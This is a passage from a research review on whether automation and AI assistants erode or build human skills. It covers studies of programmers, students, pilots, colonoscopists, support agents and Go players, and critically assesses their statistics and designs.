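The standard evidence on forgetting has nothing to do with automation. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 178 results from experiments that mostly trained people on a task, tested them, left them without practice for a while and tested them again. They measured the loss as

*d* = (average score after the gap − average score straight after training) / standard deviation

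If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of −1 means the average person now does about as well as someone who ranked 16th from the bottom among 100 freshly trained people.

| Time without practice | Results | People | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | 3 | 45 | 0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 3,325 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 680 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 766 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 2,656 | −0.65 |
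| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 302 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 670 | −1.03 |
| Over a year | 3 | 275 | −1.27 |

People presumably don't regain a skill between the second week and the third month, so the bumps must come from different experiments using different tasks. The abstract gives the loss after a year as −1.4, which doesn't match the table. The paper also wrongly interprets that figure as the average person performing at less than 92 per cent of their earlier level. A *d* of −1.4 means that the average person scores below about 92 per cent of people fresh from training.

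Losses averaged larger on cognitive tasks (−1.15) than on physical ones (−0.75), and larger where researchers scored accuracy (−1.00) than where they scored speed (−0.32). These comparisons overlap, because researchers scored most of the cognitive tasks on accuracy. Judging whether a household can repay a loan is a cognitive task in which accuracy matters, so it is the kind of task where losses were larger.

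Later reviews disagree about how quickly the loss sets in. Tatel's *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023) applied the 1998 method to studies from the same era but kept only skills with a physical component, such as inserting a breathing tube. The estimated loss within a week shrank from −1.01 to −0.13. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a review of 457 reports on such skills, estimates that people lose half their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months without practice and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* found an average loss of −0.38 for training relevant to workplaces, with no clear linear relationship between the loss and the time without practice.

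These rates don't apply directly to people who work with automation. Most of the 1998 results came from laboratories, where people had only just learned the task. An officer who assessed households for ten years has practised far more. She also still reads about loans every day, whereas Arthur and colleagues excluded studies in which people rehearsed the task, even mentally. Her skill probably fades more slowly than the table suggests, but these data are not enough to estimate how much more slowly.

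### Predictions that disappeared halfway

In *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*, Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022) withdrew a prediction tool from people who had used it to learn a new task. Their 291 participants, recruited online in Britain, made 60 investment choices. A safe asset always paid 2 units, while a risky one paid 4 if the market was high and nothing if it was low. Four "experts" said which state the market was in, but their reliability depended on the wider economy, which participants could not see. For example, the first expert was right 80 per cent of the time in a good economy and 50 per cent in a bad one, and the reverse was true of the second. Participants saw the true state of the market after each choice, so they could gradually work out which experts to trust.

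About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw predictions from a machine-learning model that was right about 85 per cent of the time. After 30 choices, the predictions stopped without warning.

| Share of choices that were correct | First 30 choices | Last 30 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction in the first half only | 71.7% | 61.9% |
| No prediction at any time | 60.2% | 65.1% |

After the prediction was withdrawn, the people who had used it chose correctly about 3 percentage points less often than those who never had it. The gap was 4 to 5 points in the first ten choices, then narrowed until it was no longer statistically detectable. Over the whole experiment, the people who had used the prediction still made more correct choices, with about three and a half more in the first half and about one fewer in the second. An organisation whose software rarely fails would accept that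 later loss for the earlier gain, unless mistakes during a failure are unusually harmful.

Nobody knew the experts' pattern at the start, so this is a failure to acquire skill, as Bauer and colleagues describe it. They attribute it to blind trust. As the first half went on, participants overruled the prediction less often and got no better at telling when it was wrong. The first prediction happened to be wrong for 12 per cent of those with the tool, which allowed a partial test of this explanation. They later overruled the tool more often than the rest (26 per cent of the time against 20 per cent) and made more correct choices once it was gone (65.4 per cent against 61.4 per cent).

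This comparison is clever because participants did not choose whether to see an early error, but it depends on about 18 people, and the difference would not be statistically significant by the usual standard. The main result is probably also less certain than it looks, because the significance tests seem to treat every choice as independent, although each person made 30 choices in each half.

### Engineers learning an unfamiliar library

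In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers did the work, describes the participants as mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

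The programmers with the assistant averaged about 50 per cent on the quiz, and those without it about 67 per cent. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, so one of the figures is slightly off. The programmers with the assistant were not significantly faster on average, but all of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it did not.

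The largest gap was on questions about diagnosing errors in code. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned from this. If so, the assistant removed practice in the skill people need to check an assistant's work. However, Shen and Tamkin had not planned the breakdown by type of question in advance, so this result is tentative and needs further testing.

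Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users by how they had used it.

| What people did with the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
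| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

People who asked for explanations scored about as well on the quiz as those with no assistant, or better. But people chose their own approach, so this doesn't show that a company could protect its engineers' learning by telling them to ask for explanations. Someone who is curious or already strong may ask more conceptual questions and would have done well on the quiz anyway. An average over two people is also weak evidence.

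The experiment shows that juniors who used AI learned less about one library, Trio, in one sitting. Nobody tested whether they would catch up with a second project or after a week of using Trio. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* went further, reporting the experiment as showing that juniors who use AI "never learn to debug".

### Giving up sooner

Using an assistant may also change how hard people try afterwards. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in three online experiments, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Participants solved fraction problems in the first two experiments and answered reading questions like those in American college entrance tests in the third. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already primed with the answers. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants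 could skip any problem, and the researchers used the skip rate to measure persistence.

| Last three problems | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

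The first experiment exaggerates the gap. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. They excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which left more weak performers in the AI group. They acknowledged the problem and fixed it in the second experiment with a short test beforehand. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

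Skipped problems counted as unsolved, so part of the gap in solving arose because people who lost the AI skipped more problems. Skipping doesn't explain the whole gap, because they also got fewer of their attempts right. Dividing problems solved by problems attempted gives success rates of roughly 71, 79 and 83 per cent for them in the three experiments, compared with 83, 83 and 90 per cent for people who never had AI.

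Forgetting is unlikely to explain the rest, because adults don't forget fractions in a quarter of an hour. The people without AI had just worked through 11 or 12 problems, with the right answer shown after each mistake, and that sort of practice brings back a rusty skill. In the second experiment, people who said they used the AI mainly for answers solved 65 per cent of the last problems, while those who said they asked for hints solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who never had the AI. The groups had done about equally well beforehand, though they too had chosen how to use the AI.

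The evidence on persistence is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because a clear difference in skipping appeared in only two of the three experiments, and one of those had the exclusion problem. The stakes were also very low. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so someone annoyed at just having lost a helpful tool could skip the remaining problems without losing pay, whereas a loan officer who skips a file has to explain it to her manager.

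### Students who learned less, and students who learned more

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave some of roughly 1,000 Turkish high school students a chatbot based on GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that the unrestricted version raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but that students who had used it then scored 17 per cent lower in an exam without AI than students who had never had it. Bastani and colleagues say that students had used the chatbot as a "crutch". Another version, which gave hints prepared by teachers instead of solutions, raised practice scores by 127 per cent and did not detectably lower exam scores. Because the researchers decided who got which version, this is much better evidence for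 hints than the comparisons in which people chose their own group.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result with an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test right after the session and 3.9 points higher a week later. They also wrote better essays without help a week later. The gains faded among the few who had mostly let the AI write for them.

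The two experiments on adults learning something new used the same model and time limit, so these can't explain why the results differ, but the instructions might. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them partly for their performance. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could, and paid everyone a flat fee. Most workplaces are closer to Shen and Tamkin's setup, because employees have to get something done and any learning is a by-product.

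Other experiments from 2026 mostly found small harms or none:

- *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that AI raised scores while people had it and made no reliable difference afterwards. People who had used AI nevertheless rated their own success in the unaided round higher than the others did.
- In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles improved by 1.95 points without AI, by 1.66 when AI help was expensive and by 1.32 when it was cheap. The order is what one would expect if AI displaces practice, but the evidence is weak (*p* below 0.10 on a one-sided test).
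- *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested how well 55 students remembered code they had just submitted. Those who had used AI got better marks for the code but recalled 41 per cent of what the test asked about, against 53 per cent for the others. The gap was the same 48 hours later.

The memory result indicates that the students with AI took in less to begin with. If AI had made them forget faster, the gap would have grown over the two days, but it was already at its full size when the session ended.

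### What it would take to show that people lost a skill

| Outcome | What a study has to do | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Losing an old skill | Test experienced people unaided, let some of them use the tool for months, then test everyone again | Arthur and colleagues, on disuse without automation |
| Failing to acquire a new skill | Start with people who can't do the task and let only some of them learn it with the tool | Bauer and colleagues; Shen and Tamkin; Bastani and colleagues |
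| Trying less hard without the tool | Record giving up separately from wrong answers | Liu and colleagues |

No experiment that withdrew a tool meets the requirements in the top row. The Finnish accountants who lost their software illustrate the loss of skill better than any laboratory study, although nobody had tested them beforehand.

The most obvious limitation of Bauer's and Liu's experiments is that they were short. Bauer's participants spent about half an hour on the whole experiment and Liu's about a quarter of an hour, and both teams measured unaided performance immediately. Some effects do last, since Fan describes a 2025 experiment by Barcaui in which students who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) follows a commercial mathematics platform for nearly three years after ChatGPT's release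 and concludes that AI cut both study time and learning. It can cover such a long period because it is not an experiment. It compares problems that AI could easily answer with other problems, and supervised work with unsupervised work, so other changes in how students studied might explain part of the result.

Small samples probably inflate the effects. In Shen and Tamkin's last pilot, with 20 people, those who used the assistant scored 1.7 standard deviations lower on the quiz than those who didn't. In the main study, with 52 people, the difference was 0.74. Fan cites a review of 56 studies of AI and learning, only 21 per cent of which had enough participants to meet a minimum standard. Some participants in online experiments also cheat. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 per cent of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the next pilot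 despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin changed platforms and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use AI on the final problems, and secret use could have biased the result in either direction.

The assistants in several of these experiments are also well out of date. The one Shen and Tamkin tested could answer questions and write code in a chat window, but a person still had to decide what to ask and put the answer in place. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use agents that do the whole task. This seems likely, since some of their participants learned by working out what to ask.

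Very few participants were experts at the task they were tested on. Employers have little reason to let a researcher take a working tool away from experienced staff, and for a skill such as colonoscopy, doing so could put patients at risk. Contractor and Reyes mention one experiment that did include experts, in which Autor and colleagues (2026) studied patent lawyers using an AI drafting assistant. Senior lawyers did better on later work without the assistant, but junior lawyers did not. One explanation is that senior lawyers can tell which of the assistant's suggestions are worth learning from. If so, such tools may be less useful for training junior lawyers than some firms hope.

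## Measured performance of pilots, doctors, support staff and Go players

Researchers can switch off the automation in a flight simulator without endangering anyone, so they can test experienced pilots in a way that employers in other fields rarely allow. Hospital and call-centre records show how staff perform when the software is off. Because many of the people in these studies had practised their work for years, the results come closer than those of the online and classroom experiments to showing whether people lose a skill they once had.

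### Airline pilots without their automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots who had flown almost 18,000 hours on average. In this aircraft, the autopilot moves the controls, and the flight director shows the pilot which way to steer. The flight management computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and directs it to the next point. Another system warns of faults. The researchers switched these systems off in different combinations. A second pilot, who was working with the researchers, carried out tasks on request but never pointed out a mistake.

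The pilots' skill at flying by hand remained fairly good. During the arrival, pilots without the autopilot or flight director strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases, compared with 1 of 48 with full automation, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with all these aids off.

Partial automation caused more trouble when pilots had to break off a landing and climb away. They made speed errors in 12 of 32 cases with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but in only 2 of 32 with both off. Casner and colleagues had also seen speed errors earlier in the flight, and suspected that some pilots did not fully understand how the automatic throttle worked without the autopilot.

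Pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacon without the flight management computer.

| Navigation task | Pilots who made a significant error, of 16 |
|---|---|
| Tune the beacon | 1 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 |
| Recognise the point for breaking off the landing | 7 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Fly the published heading afterwards | 6 |

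Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. The pilots still knew how to operate the old equipment, but they made mistakes when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Four of them read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it.

The researchers also disabled the fault warnings without telling anyone and then introduced three instrument faults. Pilots could still notice a fault, and remarked that something was wrong in 47 of 48 cases, but they were worse at dealing with one. When the altimeter lagged, five of the 16 pilots never checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their altitude. When a blocked sensor made every airspeed reading wrong, 15 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times. Pilots who had sometimes practised with puzzling readings at their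 airline did no better.

Nobody had tested these pilots before they came to rely on automation, so the study cannot show directly that their skills had faded. The evidence that they had is strongest for navigation, because all 16 pilots remembered thorough training with radio beacons and none had practised recently. In an experiment published in 1971, which did not involve automation, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency, tested them, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills had lasted well, but their memory for procedures and similar mental skills had deteriorated considerably.

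Casner and colleagues think pilots might keep their mental skills by closely following what the automation does. About every two minutes, they asked pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time when the flight management computer was on and 5 per cent when it was off. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. But with so few pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Some pilots may also be less attentive whatever equipment they use.

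### Disagreement over hand flying

Researchers in Germany found more deterioration in hand flying. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers from a large European airline. The airline scheduled nearly all of them at random as part of their normal duty, which avoided testing only confident volunteers. After the autopilot failed, each pilot had to follow two radio beams down to the runway by hand. The licensing limits allowed them to drift no more than one "dot" from either beam on the cockpit display.

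Seven captains and two first officers exceeded the limit. That difference could be due to chance, but the captains' typical deviation was also more than twice that of the first officers. The captains had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, compared with 16.6 for the first officers. They were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, so recent practice is only one of several possible explanations.

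The later study *Flying the Needles* (2016), by Haslbeck and Hoermann, had a better design. Its 126 randomly selected pilots included captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets, which separates rank from type of flying. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than the number of years since flight school or total flying experience did. (The samples in the two studies may overlap, so the second is not clearly an independent confirmation of the first.)

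But both fleets were highly automated. Long-haul pilots get less practice partly because one flight can take up a whole working day and includes only one landing. The comparison is therefore good evidence that hand flying gets worse with disuse, but weaker evidence about how much of that disuse automation causes. A 1995 simulator study by Veillette, summarised by Haslbeck and colleagues, provides more direct evidence about automation. It found that pilots who were used to automation strayed further from the ideal path than pilots who were not.

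The two research groups' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. Casner and colleagues counted errors big enough to matter in operation, such as drifting so far off a beam that the needle reached the edge of its scale. Haslbeck's measurements detected much smaller deviations, and the one-dot limit is about half of full scale. Hand flying can become less precise and still be adequate, as it was for 20 of the 27 captains. Casner's 16 pilots were also too few to reveal a moderate decline.

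Haslbeck and his colleagues did not test navigation without the computer or the handling of faults, so their results do not contradict Casner's more worrying results about those skills. Regulators have encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, but that would do little for these weaker skills if pilots kept the map display and the computed route on while they practised.

### Colonoscopy in Poland before and after AI

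During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and removes them. Detection software analyses the video as the doctor works and marks possible growths on the screen. Hospitals judge doctors largely by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 for a trial. The software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months afterwards. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the software arrived so that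 doctors could get used to it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

Adenoma detection without AI fell from 28.4 per cent of examinations (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower.

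| Centre | Detection before | Detection after, without AI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

Detection fell at every centre, but by far the most at the two that had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean. A centre that has had an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three, with or without new equipment. Without Centre 3, the overall fall would be about 4.5 points and would no longer be statistically significant, partly because fewer examinations would remain.

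### Objections to the Polish result

The trial assigned days with and without AI, but it did not assign patients to the months before and after. Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to examine more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382, including those with AI, in the second. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers differences between the patients a major concern even after the adjustments. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who also advised caution about blaming AI alone.

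The recorded differences between the earlier and later patients are too small to explain the 6-point fall in adenoma detection. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 per cent of younger ones. For age alone to cause the fall, the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points, but the median age only fell from 62 to 59. The later group also included more men, which should have raised detection because men tend to have more adenomas. A difference between the patients that the researchers could not adjust for could quite possibly explain the fall, since the records lack a reason for more than a third of the examinations.

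One of the study's figures supports this explanation. When the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, less than the 28.4 per cent without it a few months earlier. An analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that such software raises detection by about 8 percentage points. If it helped that much in Poland, either the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had become much worse at finding them. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerated the benefit, because using AI on some patients may have made doctors less careful with the comparison group. The Polish figures fit both accounts, but if the later patients had fewer adenomas, the doctors need not have lost any skill.

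The study also has no data on withdrawal times. Doctors do most of their searching while they slowly withdraw the instrument, so they find less if they hurry. If the longer patient lists made them hurry, detection would have fallen with or without AI.

Critics also point to other measures that did not clearly decline. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find this hard to square with a genuine loss of skill:

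| Outcome, examinations without AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Examinations that found cancer | 6 of 795 | 8 of 648 |

This objection is weaker than it sounds. The number of adenomas found per examination fell by a fifth, about the same proportion as the detection rate, though the fall was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.071). Advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could have missed a rise or fall of almost half. They are also generally larger than other adenomas, and a less attentive doctor would probably miss small adenomas first.

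The word "deskilling" in the title is harder to defend. In the later period, the doctors still performed 648 of 1,382 examinations without AI. With that much unaided practice, people with decades of experience are unlikely to forget in three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less motivated and less focused when the software was off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the image when they had AI. If that habit carried over to days without it, the effect would be more like the lower persistence that Liu and colleagues measured than like forgetting.

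Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation" in a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Doctors who expect the software to spot growths may put less effort into looking for them and more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about the growths. This could be a sensible use of attention while the software works. But the Polish study did not measure how well doctors did those other things, so there is no evidence that patients gained anything in return. In a published reply, the Polish team described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials.

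### Results from Japan and Norway

A Japanese hospital installed detection software in half of its examination rooms, and Okumura and colleagues followed the results from January 2021 to December 2023. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) compares 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. The researchers had divided the doctors into high detectors, who found adenomas in at least 25 per cent of patients before the software was installed, and low detectors.

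The researchers tracked performance with a cumulative sum. In a simple version, a doctor expected to find adenomas in 25 per cent of examinations gains 0.75 points for each examination in which she finds one and loses 0.25 for each in which she does not. The running total stays roughly level while she performs as expected, rises if she improves and falls if she gets worse. In examinations without AI, the high detectors improved and the low detectors showed no significant change. Regression to the mean would have lowered the high detectors' results, which makes their improvement more impressive.

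An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that it came from a single centre and that the research team included developers of the software. It also wrongly stated that the Polish decline occurred especially among less experienced doctors, when all 19 were highly experienced.

Henry and East challenged the Japanese result in a February 2026 letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. They pointed out that doctors in the study had found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI, and suggested that the software might distract doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* gives the counts as 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. The team argued that software designed to help with small, subtle growths would hardly affect whether a doctor saw these cancers,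 which averaged about 2 centimetres across. They thought it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in some unmeasured way.

The percentages in the reply (1.8 and 0.7) do not fit 2,356 patients in each group and seem to be shares of all the growths found. As shares of patients, the figures would be about 1.3 and 0.7 per cent, so one is still nearly double the other. The team defends the software by arguing that the matching left more cancers in one group. If that is right, the matching may also have left more adenomas there, which would weaken the study's main finding.

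In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted a colonoscopy as a success if the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Examinations that found a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
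|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the software. In the last phase, after they lost it, their odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors (odds ratio 1.03, confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). Without that adjustment, they seem to have kept part of the gain, mainly because three of the seven, who found polyps less often than the others, performed only 56 examinations between them in that phase.

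For the experienced doctors, the ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The corresponding ratio in Poland was 0.70, below that interval. Neither ratio was adjusted for patients' age or sex. A loss as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely among the experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial, at least for polyps of that size.

### What could reconcile the colonoscopy studies

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
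|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | One centre, novices excluded | 6 experienced, 7 less so |
| Use of AI while researchers measured unaided work | On other days | In other rooms | Withdrawn |
| What counted | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Detection without AI | Fell by 6.0 points | Steady or better | No significant change |

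Differences between the Polish patients could explain the whole conflict. If part of the Polish fall was real, the Norwegian trial may not have detected a similar one because it did not count tiny growths, which are mostly what a less attentive doctor would miss. The Japanese study did count them, but it looked at how detection changed over three years, so a drop in the first few weeks followed by steady performance might not show up clearly.

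Doctors in Poland and Japan also alternated between working with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors stopped using it completely. A doctor used to a marker on the screen may search less thoroughly on an occasional day without it, but readjust within a week or two after losing it permanently. Nobody has tested this, though it would be easy to compare the first 20 examinations after withdrawal with the next 80.

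On present evidence, using this kind of software does not normally seem to cause a lasting loss of 6 points, though it could still cause a smaller or temporary lapse of attention. Of the studies that *Augmentation or erosion?* covers, only the Polish one measured unaided performance after exposure to AI and found a loss. The review treats that result as an early signal. A September 2026 review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence inconsistent.

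The software in the Polish and Norwegian studies added little to experienced doctors' detection, so these doctors had little reason to depend on it. A much better tool might have a larger effect. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that decides how much to spend on keeping people able to check work themselves. With a mediocre automated checker, the organisation catches 86.8 per cent of errors while the checker works and 75.0 per cent when it first fails. With an excellent one, it catches 99.3 per cent while the checker works but no longer pays for routine practice, so it catches only 21.5 per cent when the checker fails. These figures depend on the model's inputs, but they are a reason not to assume that reassuring results from weak tools also apply to strong ones.

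### Customer support during software outages

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, provides evidence of people learning from automation. The study covered more than 5,000 support agents at a business software company, who answered customers' technical questions by text chat. The company gradually introduced a tool that read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Its developers had trained it on past conversations so that it would learn what the most successful agents did.

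Support agents with the tool resolved about 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled agents gained most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work dropped a little.

The tool sometimes stopped working, which let the researchers see how agents performed without it. During these outages, agents still handled chats faster than they had before the tool was introduced. The gain was larger for those who had used it longer, and especially for those who had followed its suggestions closely. This suggests that agents had learned from the tool, since otherwise their speed should have returned to its original level.

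Outages were rare and temporary, so they show little about how long the learning would last if the company dropped the tool. The outage results measure how fast agents replied, not whether the replies were correct. Agents also chose how closely to follow the suggestions, so those who followed them most may already have been keener to learn. Many of the people who gained most were new to the job, so their results are more relevant to whether a tool helps people learn a skill than to whether experts lose one.

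The agents had good conditions for learning. Each suggestion was a worked example of the reply they should write, they read many of them every day, and they soon found out whether the customer's problem was solved. By contrast, a mark on a colonoscopy image shows the doctor where to look but not how to search the rest of the bowel. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who had the assistant write all their code could finish without reading it closely.

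The same process can spread an assumption. Weaker agents began to write more like the strongest ones, which helps as long as the strongest agents' methods are right. Suppose the best agents have always told customers to reinstall a program when a certain error appears, and an update then makes this unnecessary. New agents would learn the old advice from the tool and might keep giving it even when the tool is down. The agents' retained speed shows that they learned what the tool taught, but not whether they questioned it.

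### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional players of Go, a board game in which two people compete to surround territory, revised long-held assumptions after machines overtook them. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021 to see whether human play had changed.

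They measured the quality of each move with a Go program much stronger than any person. The program estimated the player's chance of winning after the move actually played and after the move it would have chosen itself. The quality score was

*quality* = 100 − (*chance of winning after the program's move* − *chance of winning after the player's move*)

with both chances in per cent. If the program's move would give a 54 per cent chance and the player's gives 51, the player scores 97.

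The researchers measured a game's novelty by how early it departed from every earlier game in their records. A game that did so at move 10 was more novel than one that did so at move 20.

Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played new moves more often, and these moves became associated with better decisions. A well-known example is an early invasion of the corner at the 3-3 point. Teachers had long discouraged it because it secures a little territory but strengthens the opponent's position outside. Professionals took it up after the programs played it often.

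The study has no comparison group of professionals who had never heard of AlphaGo, so the evidence for AlphaGo's effect is the timing of the change. Some of the improvement may also come from memorised openings. A player who copies a sequence that a program often plays will score well when a similar program rates her moves, even if she can't explain them. A move can also be new to human records but familiar to anyone who has practised against software, so "novel" does not always mean that a person thought of it. Still, professionals gave up conventions that generations of players had taught, and this is the clearest measured case of a machine leading people to revisit their beliefs.

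Go players have several advantages that workers in most automated workplaces, including the loan officer at the invented bank, lack. In tournaments they still have to choose every move themselves, so they keep getting the practice that maintains their skill. They learn the result of a game within hours or days. Once strong programs became freely available, players could also enter any position, try an alternative move and see how the estimated chance of winning changed.

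A bank could recreate some of these conditions. Officers could assess a sample of applicants before seeing the score. They could also change one input at a time, for example by replacing three payslips with a full year's income, and see how the score changes. The bank could lend to a few people it would normally refuse and record whether they repaid. That would take months or years, so the officers would learn far more slowly than Go players do.

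The Go players' case would still differ from the bank's in two ways. First, the aim of Go is fixed, so players revised their methods and the beliefs behind them without having to ask whether winning was the right goal, which in Argyris's terms would be questioning the setting on the thermostat. Second, the players gave up their own assumptions, whereas the payslip rule is built into the bank's software.

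Players were much less successful at finding faults in the programs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest programs available. The attacking program won more than 97 per cent of its games, mostly by leading KataGo into a blunder involving a large ring of stones. Professionals had studied such programs for years without exposing this weakness. After the researchers described the trick, a strong amateur used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

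## What workers report about their own skills and vigilance

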